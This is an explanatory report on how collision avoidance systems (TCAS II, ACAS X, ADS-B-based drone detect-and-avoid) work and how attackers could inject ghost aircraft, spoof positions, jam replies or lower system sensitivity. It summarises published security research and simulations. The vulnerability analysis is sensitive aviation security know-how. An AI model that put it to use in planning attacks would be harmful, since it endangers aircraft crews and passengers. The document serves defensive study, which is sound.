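# Adversarial and cyber threats to the detection of nearby aircraft in automated avoidance systems

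## How an aircraft detects and avoids other aircraft automatically

Detect and avoid is the function that lets an aircraft, usually one without a pilot on board, find other aircraft and keep clear of them. Airliners have carried a narrower version since the 1990s, a collision avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft by radio and instructs the crew to climb or descend in the last half-minute or so before a likely collision. In both, software chooses the manoeuvre from data about the surrounding traffic, and much of that data arrives by radio with no proof of who sent it.

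The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, describes collision avoidance as the last of three layers of protection. Airspace design and flow planning keep streams of traffic apart, controllers separate individual aircraft, and the airborne system handles conflicts that the first two layers miss. It works independently of controllers and ground radar, so a mistake on the ground does not necessarily affect it.

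This last layer was developed in response to accidents. A 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people and pushed airlines and authorities to work on an airborne system. A 1986 collision over Cerritos, California, led the US Congress to make one compulsory. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that jet traffic has grown eightfold since 1970 while the rate of mid-air collisions has fallen almost a hundredfold, to about one in 650 million flight hours. Better radar and procedures also contributed to this decline.

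Every automated avoidance system follows the same steps. Sensors detect a nearby aircraft, and software combines successive readings into a track, a running estimate of that aircraft's position and motion. A threat test compares the track with set limits. If there is a threat, an avoidance policy (a rule, a table or a neural network) selects a manoeuvre. Engineers call the aircraft carrying the system "own aircraft" and any aircraft the system tracks an "intruder", whether or not it is dangerous.

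### Where the traffic data come from

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which most airliners carry, detects nearby aircraft by interrogating their transponders, radio units that answer a short radio query with a coded reply. Older Mode A/C transponders answer any suitable query strong enough to trigger them. Each newer Mode S transponder has a unique address, which it broadcasts about once a second so that TCAS can interrogate that aircraft alone. According to the 2011 TCAS booklet from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), TCAS interrogates a distant Mode S aircraft every five seconds and a close one every second.

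Own aircraft obtains the distance by timing the reply. Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024), in *On a Collision Course*, a paper on radio attacks against TCAS, give the formula for Mode S:

R = (c/2)(ΔT − 128 µs)

The distance to the intruder is R = c(ΔT − 128 µs)/2, where c is the speed of light and ΔT is the time from sending the interrogation to receiving the reply. A Mode S transponder pauses for 128 microseconds before it answers, and the division by two accounts for the signal travelling out and back. If the reply arrives after 148 microseconds, the signal has spent 20 microseconds in the air and travelled 6 km, so the intruder is 3 km away. The interrogating aircraft measures ΔT itself but assumes that the intruder's transponder keeps exactly to the standard pause. Each microsecond of departure from that pause shifts the computed distance by 150 metres.

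TCAS also measures the intruder's bearing from the angle at which the reply reaches its antenna, though much less accurately. The intruder's transponder reports its altitude in steps of 25 or 100 feet, and TCAS has no independent measurement to check the report against. Because TCAS commands only vertical manoeuvres, its choice between a climb and a descent depends on a value that the intruder supplies. If the reply contains no altitude, TCAS can warn of the traffic but cannot command a manoeuvre. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

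With Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B), an aircraft works out its position from GPS or a similar satellite system and broadcasts it, unencrypted, with its altitude and identity. A receiver gets an accurate position without transmitting anything, but it relies entirely on the sender's report. Some TCAS units have an optional feature, hybrid surveillance, that uses these broadcasts to reduce the number of interrogations. According to the FAA booklet, while an intruder is far from being a threat, the unit follows its broadcasts and checks them with an interrogation once a minute. Once the intruder is near in either altitude or range, the unit checks every ten seconds. When the intruder is near in both, the unit switches to interrogating it every second, so that every advisory should be based on a distance the unit has measured itself.

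US law requires airliners to transmit ADS-B, but the cockpit receiver, ADS-B In, has been optional. *Les compagnies aériennes américaines étudient un système de sécurité* (Lampert, Reuters, 2026) reports that American Airlines has the receiver on its single-aisle Airbuses and that United will take new wide-body aircraft with it. The rules are likely to change, as US lawmakers agreed in principle on 17 November 2026 to require receivers on most aircraft that must already transmit, according to *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (UA.News, 2026). Congress has yet to pass the measure, and the Senate's bill sets a deadline of the end of 2031.

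Aircraft that announce themselves by radio are called cooperative traffic. Gliders, ultralights and many small drones may not do so, and an avoidance system has to detect this non-cooperative traffic with its own sensors. Katz and colleagues name air-to-air radar and cameras, both visible-light and infrared, as the usual means. An onboard radar sends out pulses and times the echoes, which gives distance and direction with no help from the intruder. A camera measures direction well but distance poorly, because a small aircraft close by and a large one far off can fill the same few pixels. Software has to infer the distance from apparent size or from how fast the image grows. Microphones can pick up an engine or a propeller and give a rough direction, but sound takes about three seconds to travel a kilometre, so the aircraft has moved by the time it is heard.

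Lastly, an aircraft or its remote pilot may receive traffic data from a ground system that tracks aircraft with a radar or a network of receivers. The aircraft makes no measurements of its own in this case, so the data has the ground system's coverage and errors, plus some delay.

### From readings to a track

To predict where an intruder is going, TCAS computes its closing speed from successive distances and its vertical speed from successive altitude reports. It also discards replies that do not fit a consistent sequence. The FAA booklet calls the chance of a false track from replies meant for other interrogators extremely remote, but that assessment does not cover an attacker who deliberately sends a consistent sequence of replies.

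ACAS X, the family of systems that is to succeed TCAS II, first builds a separate track from each sensor. It then matches the tracks that belong to the same intruder, using the aircraft's identity if available and closeness of position otherwise. According to Katz and colleagues, it then passes on the data from the best source for each intruder. Because the system does not average the sources, an error in the chosen one reaches the next stage in full unless an earlier check has caught it. ADS-B has such a check, because the system must confirm the broadcast by interrogation before using it for collision avoidance.

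### The threat test

TCAS measures the danger from another aircraft by the time left until the two are closest. It approximates this time, which engineers call tau, by dividing the distance to the intruder by the closing speed, an idea that goes back to a 1956 paper by the physicist John Morrell. With distance in nautical miles (1.85 km each) and speed in knots (nautical miles per hour), multiplying the result by 3,600 gives tau in seconds.

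The tau limits depend on the aircraft's own altitude. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory, a warning to look out for the intruder, when tau falls below 40 seconds. It issues a resolution advisory, a command to manoeuvre, when tau falls below 25 seconds. An intruder 4 nautical miles away and closing at 400 knots has a tau of 36 seconds, which is low enough for a traffic advisory but not a resolution advisory. At 2 nautical miles, tau is 18 seconds and the resolution advisory is due.

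That example leaves out the altitude test and a correction for distance. To trigger an advisory, an intruder must meet the altitude test as well as the first condition. In this altitude band, a traffic advisory requires the intruder to be within 850 feet vertically or on course to reach own aircraft's altitude within the same 40 seconds. For a resolution advisory, the limits are 600 feet and 25 seconds. If both aircraft are flying level and the intruder is 3,000 feet above, it triggers neither advisory, however fast it approaches.

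The distance correction deals with slow encounters. An intruder half a nautical mile away that closes at 20 knots has a tau of 90 seconds, but a slight turn could bring the two aircraft together much sooner. TCAS therefore replaces the distance R in the division by R − D²/R, where D is a fixed minimum distance of 0.75 nautical miles for the warning and 0.55 for the command in this band. The corrected time drops to zero when R reaches D, whatever the closing speed, so the intruder in this example, already closer than 0.55 nautical miles, meets the range condition for a command. The correction has little effect in fast encounters, reducing the 36 seconds above to about 35 and the 18 to about 17.

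The limits widen with altitude, to 48 and 35 seconds above 20,000 feet. They shrink near the ground, and TCAS issues no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet. For this reason, a regional jet's TCAS gave no command to manoeuvre before the jet collided with an Army helicopter over the Potomac River in Washington on 29 January 2025, killing 67 people. The system worked as designed.

### Choosing the manoeuvre

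Once an intruder counts as a threat, TCAS models a climb and a descent by its own aircraft, each at 1,500 feet per minute after a five-second delay for the pilot to react. It normally picks the direction that gives more vertical separation at the closest point, with a preference for not crossing the intruder's altitude. It then selects the mildest command in that direction that still gives the required separation, which is 350 feet at altitudes between 5,000 and 10,000 feet. If the intruder also carries TCAS, the two units exchange messages over the Mode S link, and the unit that acts first restricts the other's choice, for instance by ruling out a climb. TCAS may strengthen or reverse a command based on later readings.

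Pilots must follow a resolution advisory even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The rule dates from the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, in which 71 people died after one crew obeyed the controller and descended while its TCAS was commanding a climb. Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding realistic attacks on airborne collision avoidance systems* that international standards expect a response within five seconds, and that some aircraft fly the manoeuvre without pilot input. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft has it, and about 62 when both have it and both crews respond. In the summer of 2026, TCAS was the last safeguard when two airliners came within seconds of colliding over Atlanta, AVweb reported. But a crew that follows the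 rule will also act on a false advisory before anyone has had time to question it.

### TCAS II, ACAS X and learned systems

EUROCONTROL counted at least 25,000 aircraft carrying TCAS II in April 2025, including airliners, freighters, business jets and military transports. The system's weakness is that its rules have accumulated over time. Katz and colleagues describe a large set of if-then conditions in which a small change can have effects that are hard to predict. They also say the system produces too many unnecessary alerts in dense traffic.

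ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of numbers. Its designers treated an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choices whose outcomes are partly random. For vertical manoeuvres, five variables describe the situation: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The designers assigned a large penalty to a collision and smaller ones to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. A computer then worked backwards from the moment of collision and stored the expected result of every possible advisory in every situation.

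In flight, the system consults this table without knowing the exact situation, so it assigns a probability b(s) to each possible situation s. The table stores a value Q(s, a) for each advisory a in situation s, and the system chooses the advisory with the highest sum of b(s) × Q(s, a) over all possible situations. This method copes with noisy sensors better than fixed thresholds do. However, the probabilities describe ordinary sensor error, and a deliberately false signal may not resemble it. Smith and colleagues point out that ACAS X depends on the same unauthenticated links as its predecessor.

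The family has six members:

| Version | Intended for | Standard published | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Airliners, as successor to TCAS II | 2018 | US and European rules accept it in place of TCAS II |
| ACAS Xo | Special procedures such as parallel approaches, as an addition to Xa | 2018 | Approved in Europe; no cockpit control panel for it existed in April 2025 |
| ACAS Xu | Large drones | 2020 | Flight tests of ACAS X-based equipment in the US, 2026 |
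| ACAS sXu | Drones with a wingspan under about 15 m | 2022 | US standard without a European equivalent in April 2025 |
| ACAS Xr | Helicopters | In preparation | Under development in January 2026 |
| ACAS Xp | Light aircraft, from ADS-B alone | None | Possible future system |

It is hard to establish how many airliners fly with ACAS Xa. The FAA set an equipment standard for it in 2020 and stopped taking new applications under the TCAS II standard in March 2022. Maggard (2023) reported in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, an FAA presentation to equipment makers, that nobody had yet applied for a certificate. The European Union (2025) has accepted ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS II on larger turbine aeroplanes since March 2025, but EUROCONTROL wrote the following month that it was unclear when the first such aircraft would fly in Europe. However, the International Federation of Airworthiness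 describes ACAS Xa as already replacing TCAS II as airlines renew their avionics.

The American debate after the Potomac accident suggests that any replacement of TCAS II by ACAS X is at an early stage. According to FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*, Congress had a bill before it in January 2026 to press the FAA for a plan to bring ACAS X into wide use. The US accident investigators, the NTSB, have recommended requiring ACAS X on new aircraft and as a retrofit on old ones. Airliners in late 2026 can still be expected to carry TCAS II, and Longo and colleagues think it will stay in use for decades because its successor has to remain compatible with it.

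Drones are further behind, partly because they often cannot climb as TCAS requires and need sensors to detect non-cooperative traffic. ACAS Xu and sXu can therefore also command turns. Unmanned Airspace reported that the FAA's updated standards for detect-and-avoid equipment and air-to-air radar took effect on 26 February 2026 and include a class of radar to support ACAS Xu. In April, AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing* described FAA-contracted trials of an ACAS X-based system around a Californian airport, in which the remote pilot received the alerts and guidance. For small drones in Europe, EUROCAE's *New Publication* (2024) announced an industry study of whether sXu could be used there. Helicopters have only a prototype, ACAS Xr. In simulations by the NTSB (2026), a helicopter equipped with it had less than half the risk of a near-collision.

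Learned systems can detect other aircraft or choose the avoidance manoeuvre. A learned detector is a neural network that finds aircraft in camera or radar data. A learned avoidance policy may imitate an existing table, as the neural networks that compress the ACAS Xu table do, or learn by trial and error in simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues treat learned policies as a research topic, say those trained by trial and error are often brittle, and expect that certifying neural networks will need new regulatory processes. Neither TCAS II nor the central table in ACAS Xa is a neural network.

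### Four ways to corrupt the traffic picture

False data can do harm in four ways, with any sensor or avoidance policy. An attacker can add an aircraft that does not exist, called a ghost, and trigger an unnecessary manoeuvre. A real aircraft can be hidden, for example when noise drowns out its transponder replies or a detector fails to recognise it in an image. The system can also track a real aircraft at the wrong distance, altitude or bearing, for example because false satellite signals have led the aircraft to broadcast a wrong position. Finally, an attacker can disable the whole function, so that the system does not respond to any intruder. Security papers often use a coarser division into false injection and denial of service, as Longo and colleagues do.

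The consequences of these attacks differ in severity. Maggard gives the FAA's severity classes for failures of ACAS Xa, which cover faults rather than attacks but carry over well enough. The FAA classes a false resolution advisory, the usual effect of a ghost aircraft, as major. It classes a missing advisory, which can result from a hidden aircraft or a disabled system, as hazardous, a more severe class that also includes incorrect advisories. A displaced position can produce any of the three, depending on where the aircraft seems to be.

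Two of the four occurred together in an accident that involved no attacker. On 29 September 2006, a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet, both equipped with TCAS II, flew towards each other at the same altitude over Mato Grosso, Brazil. The Embraer's transponder had stopped working without its crew noticing, so the Boeing's TCAS could not detect it. The Embraer's own TCAS was also in standby, because TCAS cannot run without its aircraft's transponder. Neither crew received a warning, and the aircraft collided, killing all 154 people on the Boeing.

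## What the technical standards leave open to attack

Over Mato Grosso, one transponder stopped working by accident and both crews lost their protection. Security researchers began with the technical standards to find out whether somebody could cause the same loss on purpose, or trigger a warning of an aircraft that does not exist. The standards specify the format of every message, the pause before every reply and the tests that equipment must pass. This detail is necessary because, according to Longo and colleagues, four American companies sell TCAS II units, and each unit must work with all the others and with transponders of every make and age.

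### Messages that prove nothing about their sender

A Mode S message contains a type number, some data and a 24-bit checksum, which lets the receiver detect whether noise has damaged the message. Each aircraft also transmits its address unencrypted. The address identifies the supposed sender, but anyone who has read the standard can copy an address and compute a valid checksum. ADS-B broadcasts have the same weakness. A receiver that complies with the standard must accept any correctly formed message, because stricter tests added by its manufacturer would eventually cause it to ignore a real aircraft.

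Berges, Shivakumar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Feasibility of Exploiting Traffic Collision Avoidance System Vulnerabilities*, describe the result as implicit trust that every reply comes from a real aircraft. They arranged the possible attacks as a tree, which starts from the event an attacker wants, a near mid-air collision, and branches into ways of causing it. In one branch, two aircraft are already on a collision course and the attack keeps their crews from resolving it. In another, two aircraft would have passed safely, but a ghost makes one of them manoeuvre towards the other. A further branch covers deceiving people. Safety engineers draw similar trees for equipment failures and assign a probability to each failure, but such probabilities are of little use against an attacker, who will pick whichever branch works.

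Some unauthenticated messages change how TCAS behaves without adding any aircraft to its traffic picture. For example, two TCAS units coordinate their manoeuvres by exchanging messages that contain no proof that the sender has TCAS or is even an aircraft. Ground stations can also lower an aircraft's TCAS sensitivity by radio, down to a level at which the system gives warnings but no commands to manoeuvre. This is meant to prevent needless commands, for example during approaches to parallel runways. Longo and colleagues point out that the instruction to lower sensitivity does not authenticate the ground station.

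*New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* (2025) lists the usual attacks on ADS-B: eavesdropping, jamming, and deleting, modifying or injecting messages. Injection adds a ghost aircraft, modification makes a real one appear in the wrong place, and deletion or jamming hides it. Eavesdropping does no direct harm unless an attacker combines it with something else.

### Distance as a security check

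The sender of a reply chooses the altitude it contains, but TCAS calculates the distance from the reply time. If a transmitter 10 km away waits 20 microseconds too long, TCAS places it at 13 km. Adding this delay is easy but of little use for faking an imminent collision. To appear at 7 km, the transmitter would have to begin its reply 20 microseconds sooner than a genuine transponder does, leaving it 108 microseconds instead of the standard 128 to receive the query, decode it and prepare an answer.

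Programs on an ordinary computer usually take far longer than that. Longo and colleagues, who eventually met the requirement in a laboratory, call the distance measurement a "de facto physical-layer security feature". TCAS needs the distance to calculate the time to a collision, and the protection against false replies is a side effect.

A transmitter could also appear closer than it is by replying before the query arrives, but its operator would have to predict when the target aircraft will send each query. Smith and colleagues consider this less reliable. They analysed a ground transmitter that replies to each query as it arrives, as a genuine transponder would. Its ghost always appears at the transmitter's distance from the target aircraft, so the ghost gets closer only while the aircraft is approaching the transmitter.

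The standards also limit how long such a deception can last, because an aircraft interrogates an intruder directly only when it is fairly near. Smith and colleagues calculated this range for an intruder that is not closing, the worst case for an attacker, as 3 nautical miles plus the distance covered in 60 seconds at a nominal 6 knots, or 3.1 nautical miles. An aircraft stays that close to a point on the ground for long only if it is flying fairly low. They concluded that aircraft between about 2,350 and 13,300 feet are the most exposed, a band that airliners cross on every departure and arrival.

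A stationary transmitter cannot change the direction from which its replies arrive. This hardly matters for TCAS II, which, as Longo and colleagues note, does not use horizontal movement to choose a manoeuvre. Direction should matter more for ACAS Xu and sXu, which can also command turns.

Even without an attacker, the checks can let through an intruder that does not exist. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026), a review of air taxi security, cites FAA guidance that TCAS and ACAS Xa may briefly track their own aircraft as a threat and issue a command to avoid it. The FAA asks crews to report such events.

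### Why a broadcast needs confirmation

An ADS-B receiver only listens for broadcasts, so it cannot measure an aircraft's distance by timing a reply to a query. TCAS-type collision avoidance systems must therefore confirm a broadcast by interrogation before they act on it.

Suppose a broadcast places an intruder 5 km away. Own aircraft interrogates the address in the broadcast, and the broadcast fails the check if no reply comes or if the reply time corresponds to 12 km. An attacker who wants a ghost to pass must also answer the interrogations, and then faces the timing problem again. But a single distance only places the intruder somewhere on a circle around own aircraft, so a false position elsewhere on the circle would also match the measured distance. Only the coarse measurement of direction can distinguish the false position from the true one.

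Interrogations also use radio capacity that air traffic control radars need, so designers have a reason to interrogate only as often as safety requires. Katz and colleagues cite work that has further reduced the number of interrogations by choosing when to validate a broadcast.

### Small drones that rely on broadcasts

A drone that only listens for ADS-B broadcasts cannot independently validate them. The relevant American standard for small drones, *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2023), comes from the standards body ASTM. It covers uncrewed aircraft up to 25 feet across that fly below 100 knots in airspace with few crewed aircraft. ASTM does not expect independent validation in every operation, since the risk may be low or other safeguards may exist. Operators who want to use unvalidated broadcasts must show the regulator that doing so is acceptable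 for their operation. The regulator decides case by case, and the standard does not list approved operations.

The performance figures in the standard are based on traffic that isn't trying to deceive the avoidance system. If the intruder broadcasts ADS-B, the system must cut the probability of a near mid-air collision to at most 18% of what it would be without the system. For other intruders the limit is 30%. Testers use encounters that represent ordinary flying, and the figures exclude sensor failures and corrupted logic. ASTM separately requires that hazardously misleading information occur less than once per 1,000 flight hours in low-risk airspace and less than once per 10,000 in medium-risk airspace. That limit covers undetected hardware and software faults, and a rate per flight hour doesn't predict deliberate attacks.

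Several products and prototypes depend on broadcasts. According to *Anti-collision Technologies for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021), DJI's Matrice 200 series and Mavic 2 Enterprise receive ADS-B from aircraft miles away and warn of possible collisions. The same review describes FLARM, a device that broadcasts an aircraft's path to nearby aircraft with the same equipment. Mosaic ATM's *Demonstration and Validation of RID DAA*, produced for the FAA, describes tests of a prototype that lets small drones avoid each other using Remote ID, the identification signal that American drones must broadcast.

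ACAS sXu is harder to classify. Its tracks usually come from radar but can also come from a data link between aircraft, according to *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* (2022). Whether a drone can check a broadcast therefore depends on the sensors its maker installed.

ADS-B is part of a safety-critical system on any drone whose avoidance system detects crewed aircraft by their ADS-B broadcasts. In 2020 Berges and colleagues could still argue that ADS-B did not justify expensive security changes because it was not part of any safety-critical system on an aircraft, but that argument does not hold for such a drone.

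### Old transponders and satellite navigation

TCAS can command a manoeuvre against an intruder that has only a Mode A/C transponder. Such a transponder replies with a locally assigned code or its altitude, never a permanent address. Own aircraft cannot coordinate a manoeuvre with it and may have no broadcast position to compare. The reply time gives a distance, so the physical check still works, but there is no identity to check. If TCAS ignored these replies, it would be harder to deceive but would miss real aircraft. Supporting this old equipment also limits what any later security measure could achieve, because an attacker could imitate the older transponder.

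Even a Mode S address does not reliably identify an aircraft. ACAS X matches tracks by address, so an attacker who copied a real intruder's address could attach false data to that intruder.

False satellite navigation signals can also mislead an avoidance system. An aircraft locates a broadcasting intruder by subtracting its own position from the one in the broadcast, and both positions normally come from satellites. If false signals shift the intruder's computed position by 2 km, its relative position is wrong by 2 km. If they shift the aircraft's own position instead, every broadcasting intruder appears displaced by that amount in the opposite direction. An interrogation can reveal the error because it measures distance without satellites, but a drone that only listens cannot make this check. Proof of the sender's identity would not help, since a real aircraft sent the message and only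 the position data is wrong.

Avoidance systems may also take their time from satellites. ASTM requires a consistent time for every measurement, so that software can extrapolate an intruder's position to the present. Systems that use GPS time must keep working through GPS failures, and ASTM mentions dropouts in particular. Accepting a false time is a different problem from losing the signal, and one second of error misplaces an intruder flying at 120 knots by about 60 metres.

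For air taxis, natural errors in satellite positioning will make attacks harder to recognise. Ghazanfari and colleagues note that tall buildings block satellite signals and that altitude is the least stable part of the computed position. An odd position over a city is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

### Ground feeds, drone identification and onboard networks

An attacker may not need to imitate a transponder if the traffic data pass through other systems. Sagetech's *UAS BAA Call 005 Final Report*, from a project for the FAA, describes sending ground-radar tracks to the onboard tracker of ACAS Xr over the aircraft's command link. Reliable Robotics' *UAS BAA Call 005 Final Report* covers a similar design from the American standard DO-365C, which had not yet been validated when the company began its flight tests. Ground radar detects aircraft by their echoes, so false transponder messages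 do not affect it, but detection then also depends on the command link.

The link between a small drone and its ground station is often poorly protected. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari et al., 2026) examines MAVLink, a widely used protocol for this link, which sends messages in plain text. Its second version offers optional signatures, but adoption remains limited.

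Drone traffic management will also distribute traffic data through internet services. Sharifi and colleagues list stolen credentials, intercepted connections and tampered datasets as ways to corrupt these feeds. Delay alone can make the data unsafe to rely on, because a crewed aircraft at 120 knots covers about 620 metres in ten seconds, slightly more than the 2,000 feet of horizontal separation that ASTM uses to define "well clear" for small drones. Sharifi and colleagues also report that many implementations treat any encrypted web connection as secure, although encryption does not show that the data are correct. According to Ghazanfari and colleagues, the FAA's specifications for air-taxi services define message formats but do not require proof of where the data came from or how fresh they are.

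Remote ID has a similar weakness. Small drones generally use it instead of ADS-B, which would become congested if they all transmitted on it. Sharifi and colleagues warn that anyone can broadcast the identity and position of a drone that does not exist. The false broadcast misleads whoever is monitoring the airspace, and it could cause a manoeuvre if a drone uses Remote ID for avoidance, as in the Mosaic ATM prototype.

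Attackers could also target an aircraft's onboard networks. TCAS receives its own aircraft's altitude and speed over the data buses that connect the avionics, and a wrong altitude would make every intruder appear higher or lower relative to the aircraft than it is. Ghazanfari and colleagues cite a study in which flooding a common type of bus, ARINC 429, suppressed navigation data. They also discuss pilots' tablets, which hold charts and manuals and may connect to public Wi-Fi as well as to aircraft systems. Malware on a tablet would reach the avionics only if the separation between the networks failed.

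Malicious software could also arrive in an update from a supplier. For air taxis, this risk is so far inferred from other industries, as in the SolarWinds breach, where attackers hid malicious code in a software company's updates. For small drones, ASTM addresses this route by requiring that only authorised people change the software, hardware or configuration, that they confirm each change is correct, and that the system block unauthorised access during operation. These security clauses do not cover false traffic data from outside, so a system can satisfy all of them and still turn to avoid a ghost aircraft.

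### What the documents cannot settle

A missing safeguard does not prove that an attack is feasible. Berges and colleagues had no real TCAS unit, so they tested their ghost generator with two simplified aircraft models that tracked each other at zero speed. Even in their best radio test, nearly 60% of the replies went missing. Longo and colleagues describe another researcher's earlier attempt on an operational TCAS device, in which the replies came too late by a factor of more than a thousand. Nobody could tell from the standards alone whether better engineering would close that gap.

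The two surveys from January 2026 collect threats from many publications, but their summary tables mix attacks that researchers have carried out with ones that have only been suggested. Ghazanfari and colleagues do mark the difference in places. They found no documented attack on air-taxi telemetry, a threat they call "largely hypothetical", and no public evidence of attacks on air-taxi navigation databases. This lack of reports is not very reassuring, however, since Sharifi and colleagues note that public vulnerability databases rarely record attacks on drones.

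The documents also do not establish the consequences of an attack. With TCAS, the thresholds are enough to work out when a false intruder would trigger a command. With ACAS X, Smith and colleagues found the outcome harder to predict without running the software. Pilots may follow a false command or switch the system to a lower setting. Collision avoidance systems on other nearby aircraft will react to the first aircraft's manoeuvre. An attacker could start this sequence but would have little control over how it ended.

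| Data source | Kind of corruption | Physical obstacle | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode S replies | Ghost aircraft, false altitude | To seem nearer, a transmitter must answer sooner than a genuine transponder | Standards analysis, simulation, laboratory attack on certified equipment |
| Mode A/C replies | Ghost aircraft without an address | Reply time still gives a distance | Standards analysis |
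| Ground commands to TCAS | Loss of commands to manoeuvre | Radio range only | Laboratory attack on certified equipment |
| ADS-B with interrogation | Ghost or displaced aircraft | Measured distance must agree with the broadcast | Standards analysis |
| ADS-B alone | Ghost, hidden or displaced aircraft | Radio range only | Demonstrations with low-cost radios |
| Satellite navigation | Wrong position for own aircraft or intruder | Disagreement with inertial sensors or measured distance | Experiments and incidents |
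| Radar | False echoes | Echo must match the timing of the radar's own pulses | Threat surveys |
| Cameras with learned detectors | Hidden aircraft | Pattern must be visible to the camera | Tests on image datasets |
| Ground and internet traffic feeds | Ghost, hidden, displaced or delayed aircraft | None, but the attacker needs access to the network or service | Threat surveys, by analogy with other industries |
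| Remote ID | Ghost drones | Radio range only | Threat surveys |
| Onboard networks and software | Wrong or missing data, disabled system | Separation between networks, control over updates | Bus-flooding study, otherwise mostly hypothetical |

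## Simulated attacks on collision avoidance logic and on pilots

After calculating which altitudes are the most exposed, Smith and colleagues ran the ACAS X software to test how it reacts to a false intruder. Several of the same researchers had earlier put airline pilots in a flight simulator and triggered collision alerts for aircraft that did not exist. The ACAS X experiment had no crew, and the pilot experiment used a commercial flight simulator's version of TCAS, so neither tested pilots together with the ACAS X software.

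### False aircraft in the ACAS X software

Smith and colleagues built their simulator around the complete reference program included in the ACAS X standard and checked that it passed the standard's compulsory tests. As input they used 6,000 real flights, 1,000 from each of six airports in the United States and Europe, which a research network of ADS-B receivers had recorded over 31 days in late 2019. They excluded flights with large gaps in the altitude data, as well as all data from below 3,750 feet, where the reports were too noisy, and from above 30,000 feet.

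The simulated attacker wants to disrupt air traffic or make it less safe, for instance by pushing an aircraft towards busy airspace or by annoying crews until they turn the system off. The attacker has specialist radio equipment, knows the systems well and transmits from a fixed place on the ground near an airport. The simulator calculated the ghost aircraft's distance and direction from the geometry and let the attacker choose only its reported altitude.

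For each flight, a search program tried many sequences of false altitudes and two transmitter positions, and kept the attack with the highest score. The score rose with each second the ghost was nearby, and much faster if the ghost caused an advisory. Each second of an instruction to change vertical speed counted ten times as much as a second of proximity alone. An attack succeeded if it produced a resolution advisory for at least one second.

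By that definition the attacker succeeded on 2,640 flights, or 44%. About 10% more received only a traffic advisory. In 85% of the successful cases the software commanded a climb or descent at some point, and in the others it could still require the aircraft to level off. The longest unbroken advisory on a flight had a median length of 25 seconds, not far from the 33-second average that EUROCONTROL has measured in real traffic.

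Whether a flight received a resolution advisory depended mostly on altitude. Among the 2,456 flights that began and ended between 2,350 and 13,306 feet, the range the researchers had already calculated to be the most exposed, 79% received one. Among the 2,779 flights that neither began nor ended in that range, only 178 (about 6%) did. The overall rate of 44% therefore depends heavily on how much low-altitude traffic the sample contains. Rates at individual airports ranged from 19% to 63%, and the airport with the lowest rate also had the fewest flights at exposed altitudes.

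Smith and colleagues reported an average deviation of 590 feet (180 metres) from the original path. The medians were 579 feet for descending aircraft, 584 feet for level ones and 901 feet for climbing ones. The average is close to the first two because 71% of the successful attacks hit descending aircraft. In ordinary operations, a departure of more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude counts as an incident, and aircraft waiting to land often circle only 1,000 feet above one another. Most of the simulated attacks left the aircraft below its intended path.

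Some of the assumptions favour the attacker. The search program knew each flight's whole path in advance and could choose the better transmitter position afterwards, whereas a real attacker has to predict the path and commit to one position. The simulator also passed every false reply straight to the avoidance logic, with none lost or late. It did not test whether real equipment would accept the replies, a problem Longo and colleagues later studied in the laboratory. Smith and colleagues nevertheless regard their attacker as a lower bound, since one who could also send replies early would have more control over the ghost's apparent distance.

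The simulated aircraft also obeyed every advisory immediately and then continued at its new altitude. A real crew has to return to its cleared altitude after the conflict, so altitude deviations caused by several advisories could add up in the simulation in a way they would not in real flight.

The 44% result is for ACAS Xa alone, and it is less clear how the results apply to TCAS II, which the simulator did not run. Smith and colleagues argue that anything that triggers TCAS will also trigger ACAS X, because the older system sets the minimum performance for the newer one. But one complaint about TCAS II is that it alerts too often, and a successor designed to alert less would not necessarily react to the same ghosts.

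### Why the attacker cannot steer the aircraft

A ghost can force an aircraft off its path, but the attacker does not choose the new path. The software's choice between a climb and a descent depends partly on the ghost's reported altitude, but also on the aircraft's own vertical speed, earlier advisories and the values in the table. In the simulation, level aircraft climbed or descended, while climbing aircraft often had to level off. Descending aircraft levelled off, ended up above their planned path or descended faster than planned.

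The ghost's distance depends on the transmitter's, so the ghost also recedes once the aircraft has flown past the transmitter. The attacker cannot keep the ghost at a threatening distance or move it to another side to push the aircraft further.

Smith and colleagues consider a mid-air collision unlikely. Berges and colleagues are more pessimistic and built their ghost generator to show that an attacker could induce near-collisions. The simulation does not settle this disagreement, because a ghost could cause a collision only by sending its target towards a second real aircraft, and each run contained only one.

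### Überlingen and the duty to obey

A ghost aircraft would be much less effective if pilots were free to check an advisory before acting on it. They lost most of that freedom after the collision over Überlingen on 1 July 2002. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau BFU, reconstructs the collision second by second. A Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were both flying at 36,000 feet under the control of Zurich, where one controller was working two screens while a colleague rested.

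The controller noticed the conflict late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the TCAS units on the two aircraft issued coordinated commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain descended. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, although the copilot questioned the descent twice, and the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart.

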